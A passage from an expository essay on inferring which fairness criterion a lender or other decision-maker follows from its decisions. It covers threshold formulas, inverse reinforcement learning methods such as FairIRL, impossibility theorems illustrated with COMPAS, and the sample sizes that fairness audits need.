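Now suppose the bank cares about equal opportunity, so that the gap is the difference in true positive rates. Approving someone affects this gap only if they would repay, which has probability q, and the size of the effect depends on how many people in their group would repay. The expected change in the penalty is λq/(Nπ1p1) for someone in Group 1 and −λq/(Nπ0p0) for someone in Group 0. The thresholds become

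c0 = c/(1 + λ/(π0p0)) and c1 = c/(1 − λ/(π1p1))

A gap in false positive rates, which is the other half of equalized odds, works the same way but depends on the number of people who would default:

c0 = (c − λ/(π0(1 − p0))) / (1 − λ/(π0(1 − p0))) and c1 = (c + λ/(π1(1 − p1))) / (1 + λ/(π1(1 − p1)))

For each of the three penalties, increasing a single number moves the thresholds apart, as *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) also describes. Equalized odds needs two such numbers, one for each error rate.

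Finally, a bank that does not care about gaps can have any pair of thresholds if it weighs its mistakes differently in different groups. It might do so out of prejudice, or because members of Group 1 ask for larger loans and the bank loses more when they default.

### An example that fits both criteria

Suppose the groups are equally large, 30% of Group 0 and 50% of Group 1 would repay, and an observer finds thresholds of c0 = 0.4 and c1 = 0.6. If the bank is penalising the demographic-parity gap, the formulas give

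c − 2λ = 0.4 and c + 2λ = 0.6

so c = 0.500 and λ = 0.050. In plainer terms, the bank considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, and would accept ten extra mistakes per thousand applicants to narrow the gap in approval rates by ten percentage points.

If it is penalising the equal-opportunity gap, the formulas give

c/(1 + λ/0.15) = 0.4 and c/(1 − λ/0.25) = 0.6

so c = 0.505 and λ = 0.039. This bank considers false positives very slightly worse than false negatives, and would accept about eight extra mistakes per thousand applicants to narrow the gap in true positive rates by ten points. Both stories fit perfectly, and neither is strange. A penalty on the gap in false positive rates fits as well, with c = 0.503 and λ = 0.060.

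As in the example, either penalty can explain any two thresholds with c0 below c1, given a suitable c and a positive λ. Under a demographic-parity penalty, c is the average of the two thresholds, weighted by the groups' shares of applicants. Under an equal-opportunity penalty, 1/c is the average of 1/c0 and 1/c1, weighted by the groups' shares of all the people who would repay. Each explanation has two unknowns, c and λ, and the observer has only two thresholds to fit, so more decisions from the same population will make the threshold estimates more precise without favouring either explanation. An equalized-odds penalty has three unknowns, so it can fit the same two thresholds in more than one way.

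### When the bank complies exactly

The problem disappears if the bank cares enough about a gap to close it completely. Zeng and colleagues show that as λ rises from zero, the gap shrinks and mistakes become more common, until the groups are exactly equal. A bank that cares about the gap has no reason to go further.

An observer can recognise such a bank from a single population. To check for demographic parity, the observer only has to compare approval rates. To check for equal opportunity, the observer can divide the sum of q over a group's approved members by the sum of q over the whole group. This gives the expected true positive rate without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. If the thresholds differ and one of these rates is the same in both groups, within the margin of error, the bank is very probably trying to equalise that rate, because unequal costs would make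 the rates match only by coincidence.

If the thresholds are also equal, equal rates are weaker evidence that the decision-maker was aiming for them. The rates may be equal only because of who happened to apply, as in the first section's table.

A bank that insists on equalized odds may also reveal its criterion by randomising some decisions. Hardt and colleagues explain that this is sometimes necessary because setting one threshold for each group may not match both error rates at once. Some applicants from the same group with the same score will then get different decisions. An observer who noticed this would still have to consider whether the bank was just inconsistent.

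Exact compliance reveals less about how strongly the bank cares about closing the gap, because the threshold formulas hold with the smallest λ that closes it, and the bank's true λ could be any larger number. The observer can still recover c. For a bank that satisfies demographic parity exactly, c is again the average of the thresholds weighted by group shares.

### When the bank only narrows the gap

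A bank with a partial preference narrows a gap without closing it. Its decisions in one population can then identify the criterion only if the observer already knows c. The observer might learn c from the bank's accounts, which show what it earns on a good loan and loses on a bad one. In the example, c = 0.500 would point to demographic parity and c = 0.505 to equal opportunity.

In practice this difference is tiny. Suppose the observer knows for certain that c = 0.5 and c1 = 0.6. Then c0 is 0.400 under demographic parity and 0.391 under equal opportunity. According to Laidlaw and Russell's formula, the observer would need about 850 decisions from Group 0 to tell these values apart with 95% confidence, even if applicants' probabilities are spread evenly. A small error in the observer's figure for c would also reverse the conclusion.

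The contrast is much clearer in a second population. Suppose a local employer closes and Group 0's base rate falls from 30% to 10%, while the bank's preferences stay the same. Under demographic parity, c0 stays at 0.40 because the formulas don't include Group 0's base rate. Under equal opportunity, c0 drops to 0.28. Among a thousand applicants, the number in Group 0 who would repay falls from 150 to 50. Funding one of them now raises the group's true positive rate three times as much as before, so the bank will take bigger risks to do it. A bank following equal opportunity therefore becomes more lenient towards Group 0 when that group becomes riskier, and an observer might easily mistake this for a change in the bank's preferences.

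The observer needs far fewer decisions to detect a difference of this size. If probabilities were spread evenly, the formula would give 63 decisions from Group 0. Few people in such a group will have a q near 0.3 or 0.4, but even if they are five times rarer than under an even spread, 314 decisions are enough.

A change in base rates does not distinguish a bank with unequal costs from one that penalises the demographic-parity gap, because both would keep their thresholds at 0.40 and 0.60. To tell them apart, the observer needs a population with different group sizes. If Group 0 makes up only 30% of applicants, each approval within it has a larger effect on its approval rate, so a bank that penalises the gap will lower c0. The table shows the thresholds that each explanation implies, with c0 first, as long as Group 1 still has the higher approval rate.

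| What explains the thresholds | Original population | Base rate of Group 0 falls to 10% | Group 0 shrinks to 30% of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the demographic-parity gap | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.33, 0.57 |
| Penalty on the equal-opportunity gap | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.28, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.57 |
| Penalty on the gap in false positive rates | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.43, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.58 |
| Unequal costs of mistakes | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.60 |

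The second population could be another branch of the bank or another year. The original thresholds have already fixed c and λ for each explanation, so the new thresholds can contradict every explanation, which would mean the bank is doing something else.

This all depends on the bank's preferences staying fixed, which is a strong assumption if the population changed because of a recession that also made defaults more expensive. If only c changed, the observer can still distinguish the two penalties. Whatever the new c is, a demographic-parity penalty keeps the difference between the thresholds at 0.20 after Group 0's base rate falls, while an equal-opportunity penalty makes c1 a little over twice c0. But if λ may have changed too, each explanation again has two unknowns, and both penalties can fit any new pair of thresholds in which c0 is lower than c1.

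## The view that a criterion can be learned as weights from demonstrations

In the last section, the observer had to guess which gap the bank wanted to narrow. A computer program can estimate how much each of many possible aims matters to a decision-maker. *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) presents one such program, FairIRL. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a university admissions board with a reputation for fairness. FairIRL would infer the board's priorities from its past decisions, so that another institution could apply the same priorities to different applicants.

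### How FairIRL finds the weights

FairIRL assumes that the decision-maker, whom Blandin and Kash call the expert, maximises a weighted sum of measures. With accuracy and two fairness measures, the expert's reward is

R = w1 × accuracy − w2 × (gap in approval rates) − w3 × (gap in true positive rates)

The gaps are absolute values, so it doesn't matter which group is ahead. An expert who cares a lot about demographic parity has a large w2, and one who cares about equal opportunity has a large w3. The program has to find these weights.

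FairIRL summarises a set of decisions by its scores on the chosen measures, rather than explaining each decision separately. Researchers call these scores feature expectations. The experiments used twelve measures: accuracy; three measures of how closely the groups match in approval rates, true positive rates and true negative rates; and each group's rates of approval, refusal, true positives and true negatives. FairIRL cannot distinguish between two sets of decisions with the same twelve scores.

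The search for weights adapts an older method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng:

1. The program calculates the expert's scores and those of a random classifier.
2. A support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two classes of points, finds the boundary that divides the expert's scores from the classifier's by the widest margin. The direction at right angles to this boundary gives the weights.
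3. A linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints, finds the best classifier for those weights.
4. The new classifier's scores join the ones that the support vector machine must separate from the expert's, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3.

The loop stops when the margin is negligible, which means a classifier has matched the expert's scores. It also stops if the margin starts to grow, which Blandin and Kash take as a sign that the program is outdoing the expert. FairIRL keeps the weights that gave the smallest margin.

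For example, suppose there are only two measures, accuracy and parity (1 minus the gap in approval rates). The expert scores 0.80 on accuracy and 0.98 on parity, and the random classifier scores 0.50 and 0.97. The expert is ahead almost entirely on accuracy, so the first weights are 1.00 for accuracy and 0.03 for parity. The best classifier for these weights might score 0.86 on accuracy and 0.80 on parity. It is more accurate than the expert, so the expert can't want only accuracy. The weights that best separate the expert from both classifiers are 0.43 for accuracy and 0.90 for parity.

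Gaps are hard to express in a linear program because they involve absolute values. Blandin and Kash therefore treat the negative of a gap as the smaller of two linear expressions, Group 0's rate minus Group 1's and the reverse. This works when the rates have fixed denominators, such as the number of people in a group who would repay. Predictive parity divides by the number of people approved, which depends on the decisions, so FairIRL cannot include it.

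The linear program needs everyone's outcome, Y, to calculate true positive rates, but the expert had to decide without seeing Y. If the program could also use Y to classify people, it would build a perfectly accurate classifier, and the expert's honest mistakes would look deliberate. Blandin and Kash therefore add a constraint requiring the classifier to treat people with the same group and features alike, whatever their outcomes. This constraint does not solve the selective labels problem.

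### What the experiments recovered

The experts in the experiments were four algorithms. Two used the method of Hardt and colleagues to adjust a trained classifier, one to achieve demographic parity and the other equal opportunity. The third targeted equalized odds, and the fourth targeted bounded group loss, which keeps the prediction error in each group below a set limit.

Blandin and Kash ran 25 trials, each with a new random sample of 25,000 records. They trained the experts on 40% of the sample, used the experts' decisions on another 30% as demonstrations, and kept the last 30% for testing. They began with Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, and used race as the protected attribute.

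The weights learned from the demographic-parity expert's demonstrations included a prominent weight on parity in approval rates, and those learned from the equal-opportunity expert included a high weight on parity in true positive rates. For the equalized-odds expert, the weights on parity in true positive and true negative rates stood out. This matches equalized odds, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates, because a gap in true negative rates is the same size as the gap in false positive rates. The weights learned from the bounded-group-loss expert showed no distinct pattern.

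For comparison, Blandin and Kash used behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to predict the expert's decisions without inferring the expert's goals. On the test records, FairIRL's classifiers matched the scores of three of the experts more closely than the cloned classifiers did. The exception was again the bounded-group-loss expert.

Knowing what an expert wants should help most when the population changes. To test this, Blandin and Kash trained classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower, using weights that FairIRL had learned from decisions about people in Massachusetts. The data came from ACSIncome, a larger dataset divided by state. The classifiers generally behaved more like experts trained on Mississippi than the clones did, although the clones were slightly closer on predictive parity for two of the experts.

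They also transferred weights from Adult to Boston Housing. The task there is to predict whether homes in a district are expensive, and the protected attribute is whether the district has an above-median share of Black residents. A clone cannot make predictions on this dataset. Classifiers using the weights of the demographic-parity and equal-opportunity experts performed much like experts trained on the housing data, and the other two did reasonably well.

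These results show that weights can transfer an aim from one dataset to another, but the experts' criteria were easy to infer. FairIRL's list of measures included the criteria of two experts and both halves of a third's. The experts also tried to close their gaps completely. A person who only wants to narrow a gap would be a harder test, and Blandin and Kash did not study human experts.

The bounded-group-loss expert may better indicate what happens with people, whose aims might not match any listed criterion. FairIRL always returns weights, so it returned them for this expert too. A user who didn't know the expert's aim would have had only the lack of a clear pattern as a warning.

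### Different weights that fit the same decisions

Blandin and Kash acknowledge that several reward functions can explain an expert's decisions equally well, which makes it harder to apply the expert's aims consistently in new settings. Their own list of measures allows this to happen, because accuracy is a weighted sum of other measures on the list. Take two groups of equal size with base rates of 30% and 50%, and write TPR and TNR for the true positive and true negative rates. Then

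accuracy = 0.15 × TPR0 + 0.35 × TNR0 + 0.25 × TPR1 + 0.25 × TNR1

Suppose one bank cares only about accuracy, while another cares only about these four rates, with these four weights. The two banks will rank every set of decisions in the same order. Both will lend to anyone who is more likely than not to repay, so we can't tell them apart from any number of demonstrations from this population. The support vector machine breaks such ties by selecting weights that are small overall, a mathematical convention that provides no evidence about the bank.

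The choice between the two sets of weights matters when they are applied to a new population. Suppose Group 0's base rate falls to 10%. The bank that cares about accuracy keeps its threshold of 0.5. For the other bank, approving a Group 0 applicant who has probability q of repaying now brings a gain proportional to 0.15q/0.1 and a loss proportional to 0.35(1 − q)/0.9. The gain is larger when q is above about 0.21, so this bank becomes far more lenient towards Group 0. A program that learned the wrong set of weights would match the expert perfectly in the original population but make different decisions from the expert in the new one. The Mississippi results suggest that such errors did little harm there, but they don't show that the weights were right.

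*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) describes the same difficulty in linear programs, where a range of objectives can make one decision optimal, and seeing that decision again does not narrow the range.

Weights are also harder to learn when measures merely tend to rise and fall together. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer how much weight simulated agents give to several values and what each value means in practice. Correlations between the values cause this difficulty in one of their two test cases, where agents choose routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. If the fastest route is usually the cheapest as well, a driver who takes it could care about either speed or cost.

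The problem also arises with real government decisions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, studied PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked households for support. They asked how much weight the ranking gave to the welfare of different kinds of household. In their model, the value of helping a household is its welfare weight multiplied by how much it benefits.

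Suppose a programme ranks poor households first. If every household would benefit equally, the programme must give the poor a higher weight. If the poor would benefit more, equal weights could produce the same ranking. If they would benefit much more, even a higher weight on the rich could produce it. Björkegren and his co-authors therefore needed to know the benefits before they could find the weights, so they used experimental data to estimate the programme's effects on consumption, child health and school attendance.

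PROGRESA was more likely to include indigenous households than others. But indigenous households benefited so much more that the ranking implied a weight 11.7% lower than that of non-indigenous households. An observer who saw only which households got support would probably have concluded that indigenous households had a higher weight. The ranking also implied extra weight for poorer, larger and less educated households, which resembled the preferences of Mexican residents in a 2021 survey.

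Björkegren and colleagues claim only that such weights are consistent with a policy, not that officials had them in mind. For example, if a racially biased official ranks households and the analyst leaves race out of the model, the official may appear to favour a certain income level instead.

### Choosing from fewer possibilities

A program has less to learn if it starts with a short list of candidates. Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Learning to Generate Fair Clusters from Demonstrations*, apply this idea to clustering, the task of sorting similar records into groups. Each demonstration shows how an expert would sort a few records. The program considers three kinds of constraint on the resulting clusters:

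- The share of people with a given characteristic, such as being married, must lie between two limits in every cluster.
- The clusters must contain similar numbers of people with a given characteristic.
- Each cluster must consist mostly of people who are alike in some respect, which makes it easier to interpret.

A single demonstration can be misleading. Suppose the true clusters each contain equal numbers of red and blue records, but the expert shows only three red ones, two from one cluster and one from another. Every cluster in the demonstration is then entirely red, so the expert appears to want uniform clusters when the real aim is balance.

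The program therefore first combines the demonstrations by merging their clusters, closest first, until the right number remains. For each type of constraint and each characteristic, it then works out the limits that the merged clusters satisfy and groups the whole dataset into clusters under that constraint. It checks how often the resulting clusters match the expert's on whether two records belong together, and picks the constraint with the most matches as the one most likely to have produced the demonstrations.

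Galhotra and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, if the expert picks records at random and the clusters are well separated or labelled. In a test with 1,000 people from the Adult data, about 20 demonstrations of five records each were enough. But when the expert showed too few records from a marginalised group, the estimated limits were wrong.

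This result depends heavily on the short list of candidate constraints. The candidates require very different clusters, and the list always included the constraint behind the demonstrations. Galhotra and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it was any constraint that would have produced the same demonstrations, though they report that such ties never occurred with more than five demonstrations. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can be much harder to separate, as in the first section's table.

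Another way to limit the possibilities is to assume a formula with few unknowns. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, suppose that a policy maker compares policies by combining everyone's utility, a measure of how well off each person would be, into a single number:

M = (w1 × u1^p + w2 × u2^p + … + wd × ud^p)^(1/p)

Here u1 to ud are the utilities of d people, and the weights w1 to wd, which add up to 1, are how much each person counts. The power p represents the policy maker's attitude to inequality. If p = 1, M is the weighted average of the utilities, so with equal weights only the total matters. As p approaches 0, M approaches the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of its weight. As p goes to minus infinity, M approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

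Choices between policies can narrow down p. Suppose two people count equally, and one policy gives them utilities of 9 and 1 while another gives them 4 each. A policy maker with p = 1 prefers the first policy because its average is 5 rather than 4, while one who cares only about the worst-off person prefers the second. The two policies tie at p = 0.5, because ((3 + 1)/2)² = 4, so a policy maker who chooses the equal policy has a p below 0.5. If the same policy maker would prefer 9 and 1 to 3 each, p must also be above 0, the value at which those two policies tie. Pairs of policies narrow the range for p much as borderline applicants narrow the range for a bank's threshold.

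Pardeshi and colleagues calculate how the number of judgements needed grows with d:

| What the policy maker provides | Each person's weight is known | Weights are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical score for each policy | Does not grow | d log d |
| A choice between two policies | log d | d log d |
| A choice that is wrong with probability ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |

If a quarter of the choices are wrong, for example, the learner needs about four times as many. These results guarantee that the learned formula will predict similar judgements well, but not that it will have the right p. If one policy in every pair is better for everybody, any p predicts the choices perfectly, so p remains unknown.

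Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with the utilities of 18 people involved in an American food charity, which an earlier project had estimated. They chose a value of p and simulated the policy maker's judgements from it. When the policy maker chose between pairs, the learned p was less consistent for a true value of −1.62 than for 1.62, apparently because changing a negative p has less effect on predictions. It may therefore be harder to measure a policy maker's concern for the worst off when that concern is strong.

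The method also assumes that the learner already knows everyone's utilities, and asking people for their preferences may not provide that information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that if each person makes only one comparison between two options, the learner cannot tell from the answers which option a more egalitarian objective should favour, even in simple models, but that two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions.

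Welfare functions also differ from the criteria in the first section. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that fairness constraints can equalize benefits but cannot express the total benefit. A learner restricted to welfare functions would return a best-fitting p even if the policy maker was following demographic parity.

### Watching the same agent with different partners

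Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to learn what agents want for themselves and how much they care about others at the same time. They assume that each agent maximises

own reward + λ × average reward of the others

In this formula, λ is the agent's concern for others. It is 0 for a selfish agent, positive for an altruistic one and negative for a spiteful one. The researchers use Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible rewards and values of λ and gives more probability to those that make the observed behaviour close to optimal.

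Several explanations can fit an agent's behaviour with one partner, but some of them will not fit its behaviour with another. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore let three agents play in all possible pairs. In a cooking game where two players prepare and deliver soup, the agents had λ values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the estimates approached these values with more recordings. With only two agents, each always had the same partner, and the estimates were worse on average than random guesses, even with many recordings.

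The comparison is good evidence that variety can matter more than quantity, as it did for the bank whose population changed. But the agents were simulated, and their behavior largely fit the method's assumptions. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assumed that all the agents wanted the same thing for themselves and that an agent's own reward depended only on its own actions, and neither assumption is safe for people. λ measures concern for other individuals, so estimating it would not show whether a decision-maker preferred equal approval rates or equal true positive rates between groups.

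### Outdoing the decision-maker instead

A program may not need to know what trade-off people are making. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) proposes that it try to do better than they do on every measure. If human decisions are noisy attempts at a reasonable compromise, the program may be able to reduce errors and all the fairness gaps at once. This would be an improvement whatever weights the people had, as long as they wanted each error and gap to be smaller.

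Their program compares its own decisions with each demonstration, here a complete set of decisions about many people. For each measure, such as the gap in approval rates, let f be the program's value and g the demonstration's, with lower values better. The penalty is

max(0, α(f − g) + 1)

If α is 20, the penalty is zero only when the program's gap is at least 0.05 smaller than the demonstration's. The program adjusts both its classifier and the α for each measure to make the total penalty small.

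Memarrast and colleagues tested this on the Adult data, this time with gender as the protected attribute, and on the COMPAS reoffending data, with race as the protected attribute. Fair-classification algorithms again stood in for people and produced 50 demonstrations for each dataset. In some tests, the researchers randomly changed 20% of the outcomes and group labels that these algorithms learned from. The four measures were prediction error and the gaps in demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

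| | Adult, no noise | Adult, 20% noise | COMPAS, no noise | COMPAS, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations that the program beat on all four measures | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Demonstrations that a standard demographic-parity method beat on all four | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |

On Adult without noise, the program and the standard method both had error rates of about 21% and gaps in approval rates of about 3 percentage points. But the gap for equalized odds was under 1 point for the program and 22 points for the standard method. The demonstrators had used the same standard method, so they left a lot of room for improvement on measures they weren't aiming at.

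When people already make efficient compromises, the program can't improve on one measure without doing worse on another, so it needs information about which matters more. Blandin and Kash add that a program that never learns the demonstrators' objectives cannot apply them in a new setting.

The approach also depends on knowing what counts as better. Suppose a university deliberately admits a larger share of applicants from a group it once excluded. The program would treat the resulting gap in admission rates as a fault to be removed. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that they assume well-intentioned demonstrators and that their program ignores any kind of fairness it does not measure. They also expect optimising the right trade-off to give better results wherever people can specify it or researchers can elicit it.

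The values of α are not a reliable guide to the demonstrators' criterion. On Adult, where the demonstrators aimed at demographic parity, α was 36 for the demographic parity gap and only 6 for equalized odds. Memarrast and colleagues explain that α has to be large for measures on which the demonstrations are already good. But on COMPAS, where the demonstrators aimed at equalized odds, α for that measure was the smallest of the four, at about 3.

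Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, combines the two approaches by learning weights to outdo the decision-maker. When people decide imperfectly, the usual methods choose weights that make their decisions seem as close to optimal as possible, which Kitaoka calls "compromise weights". Kitaoka instead looks for weights whose best decision is at least as good as the observed one on every measure. In 14 of 15 comparisons on synthetic and real data, this predicted such decisions better than the usual approach.

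Weights can serve this purpose without being the decision-maker's own. For one class of problems, Kitaoka proves that whatever the person chose, at least one of the best decisions under equal weights matches or beats it on every measure. A program could therefore match or beat everyone's decisions using the same weights, without learning what any of them wanted.

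## How often the criteria give the same decisions

The programs in the last section did best when the possible aims required different decisions. Whether the aims do depends mostly on how much the groups' base rates differ and how well the decision-maker can predict the outcome.

### When two criteria hold at once

Let p be a group's base rate, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. A bank approves a share TPR of the people who would repay and a share FPR of those who would default, so the group's approval rate is

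TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves

gap in approval rates = (TPR − FPR) × (p1 − p0)

If the base rates are equal, this gap is zero, so a bank that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity. But a bank can satisfy demographic parity without satisfying equalized odds, for example by approving half of each group while choosing carefully in one and at random in the other. If the base rates differ, both criteria hold only when TPR equals FPR. The bank is then as likely to approve a defaulter as a repayer, which no lender with any ability to predict would accept.

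For predictive parity, consider the odds that an approved applicant repays:

(TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

Equalized odds makes the first factor the same in both groups, so different base rates produce different repayment rates among approved applicants unless FPR is zero. A bank that predicts perfectly avoids this conflict, and so does one that approves only applicants who will repay but refuses some others who would have repaid. If we also require equal repayment rates among refused applicants, as Baer and colleagues do, the bank must predict perfectly.

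Other pairs of criteria are easier to satisfy together. The table in the first section meets both demographic parity and equal opportunity with base rates of 60% and 52%. Group 1 has eight more repayers, and the bank approves six more repayers there than in Group 0. It happens to approve six more defaulters in Group 0, so the approval rates match. Demographic parity is also compatible with predictive parity. If base rates are 50% and 40%, a bank could approve 40 people per hundred in each group, 30 of whom repay. It would then approve 60% of the repayers in one group and 75% in the other, which violates equal opportunity. Both cases need a particular mix of applicants, so they are unlikely to last as applicants change.

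### The impossibility theorems as evidence

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The score must be calibrated within each group, the people who would repay must have the same average score in both groups, and so must the people who would default. The last two conditions extend equal error rates from yes-or-no decisions to scores.

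A short argument shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of repayers and y that of defaulters, each the same in both groups. Then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

If x is below 1, p / (1 − p) must equal y / (1 − x) in both groups, so their base rates are equal. If x is 1, y must be 0, and the score predicts perfectly.

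When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but it might not. Giving everybody the average score would satisfy them, though it would be useless to a lender. A more informative score could violate at least one condition if the bank knew more about one group than the other, so an observer may be able to tell the criteria apart even when base rates match.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the corresponding equation for yes-or-no decisions:

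FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Predictive parity equalises PPV, the share of selected people who have Y = 1, across groups. FNR is the false negative rate, or 1 − TPR. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they must differ in FPR, FNR or both.

These theorems help an observer narrow down which criteria the decisions satisfy. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, decisions that satisfy one of the conflicting criteria must violate another, so the observer can rule out at least one criterion as a description of the decisions. The decision-maker may still have tried to satisfy that criterion and failed.

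COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, is the best-known case. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. At cutoffs of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, people above the cutoff reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Northpointe, the tool's maker, cited this predictive parity in its defence. But the error rates differed between the two groups across the whole range of cutoffs. Some critics of ProPublica's analysis said its cutoff of 4 was too low and suggested 7, but the error rates still differed at 7.

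With these base rates, Chouldechova's equation implies that if both groups had the same PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants. ProPublica's ratio was nearly two, because Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate.

The data therefore rule out equalized odds as a description of COMPAS. They also rule out demographic parity, because Black defendants were more likely to get a high-risk label whether or not they reoffended. But they don't reveal Northpointe's aim, since a developer who cared only about accurate prediction would probably also have produced a roughly calibrated score.

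### How many decisions it takes

The theorems tell us that a difference exists but not that it is large enough to notice. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an auditor needs. With equal numbers from each group, and any gap above zero counting as a violation, it becomes

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v1 + v0) / gap²

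The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The variances v1 and v0 depend on the criterion. For demographic parity, a group with approval rate s has variance s(1 − s).

Suppose a bank satisfies equalized odds with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, and the base rates are 0.50 and 0.40. Its approval rates are 0.50 and 0.44, so the gap is 0.06, and an observer needs about 1,080 people per group to detect it. If the base rates are 0.50 and 0.48, the gap is only 0.012 and the observer needs about 27,200 people per group. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap one-fifth as large requires about 25 times as many people.

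The table gives the results of this calculation for other banks that satisfy equalized odds, along with the number of people needed to show that each bank violates predictive parity.

| TPR, FPR | Base rates | Gap in approval rates | People per group to detect it | Gap in repayment among approved | People per group to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.060 | 1,080 | 0.073 | 1,140 |
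| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.012 | 27,200 | 0.013 | 30,300 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.020 | 9,800 | 0.100 | 790 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.090 | 480 | 0.023 | 3,800 |

Better prediction makes equalized odds easier to distinguish from demographic parity but harder to distinguish from predictive parity. A bank that predicts repayment very accurately approves each group at close to that group's repayment rate, so approval rates differ between groups when repayment rates do. Almost everyone it approves repays, whichever group they belong to, so predictive parity nearly holds too.

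Two groups' base rates can be so similar that even a large dataset may be too small to distinguish equalized odds from demographic parity. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) uses a Ukrainian dataset with the exam results of 389,322 school leavers. For the outcome based on the maths exam, the base rates were 30.9% for female students and 31.3% for male students, and 39.9% for rural students and 28.1% for urban students. If a selection procedure satisfied equalized odds with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, showing that it violated demographic parity would take about 750 students per group for rural and urban students, but about 890,000 per group for male and female students, which is more than the whole dataset contains.

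An observer needs more people when the groups are unequal in size. In the table's first row, the total rises from about 2,160 to about 6,000 if one group makes up only a tenth of the sample. Very small groups may never provide enough evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest share of refusals in a group that would count as evidence of a disadvantage. For example, if a bank refuses half of all applicants, refusing all four members of a group is not conclusive, because that would happen by chance one time in 16.

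Testing equal opportunity usually requires more people than testing demographic parity, because only people who would repay count towards the true positive rate. Singh and his co-authors needed about 1.6 times as many for a model that predicts income. An auditor of a real bank would also face the selective labels problem.

Finding no significant gap does not show that there is none, since the sample may be too small. Singh and colleagues suggest that auditors who want to establish fairness might reverse the test by assuming that the gap is too large and looking for evidence against that assumption.

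### How far apart the criteria are in lending

Hardt and colleagues tested how much the criteria can disagree in practice, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months counted as defaulting. The study's hypothetical lender has Asian, Black, Hispanic and white applicants, and profits from those with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Hardt and colleagues calculated the lender's most profitable policy under each criterion.

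| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone (race-blind) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The lender lost less than a quarter as much profit under equal opportunity as under demographic parity. Policies that led to the same approvals would earn the same profit, so the criteria led to different decisions here. The close result for race-blind lending is harder to interpret. People near the break-even point add little profit or loss, so two policies could lead to different decisions about many of them and earn almost the same amount.

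The policies also differed in their true positive rates, meaning the share of applicants who would not default who got loans. Under the race-blind cutoff or the most profitable cutoffs, this rate was much lower for Black applicants than for others. Under demographic parity it was higher, and under equal opportunity the rates were equal by design. An observer who could estimate these rates might therefore distinguish the policies without knowing the lender's profits.

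These differences depend partly on what counts as default. Hardt and his co-authors chose default on any account because its higher rate better illustrates the contrast between equal opportunity and equalized odds. People at the common cutoff score of 620 had an 18% chance of defaulting on some account but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. When people who would repay make up nearly all of each group, equal opportunity and demographic parity become almost the same requirement.

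### Why the measures move together

Many researchers have found that fairness measures are correlated. This doesn't make the criteria interchangeable, because two gaps can rise and fall together without ever both being zero.

Suppose people's chances of repaying in Group 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them repay. In Group 0, low chances are more common, with a density of 2(1 − q) at probability q, so a third repay. A bank approves everyone in Group 1 whose chance of repaying is above 0.5 and varies its threshold for Group 0. The table shows Group 1's rate minus Group 0's, in percentage points.

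| Threshold for Group 0 | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Repayment among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
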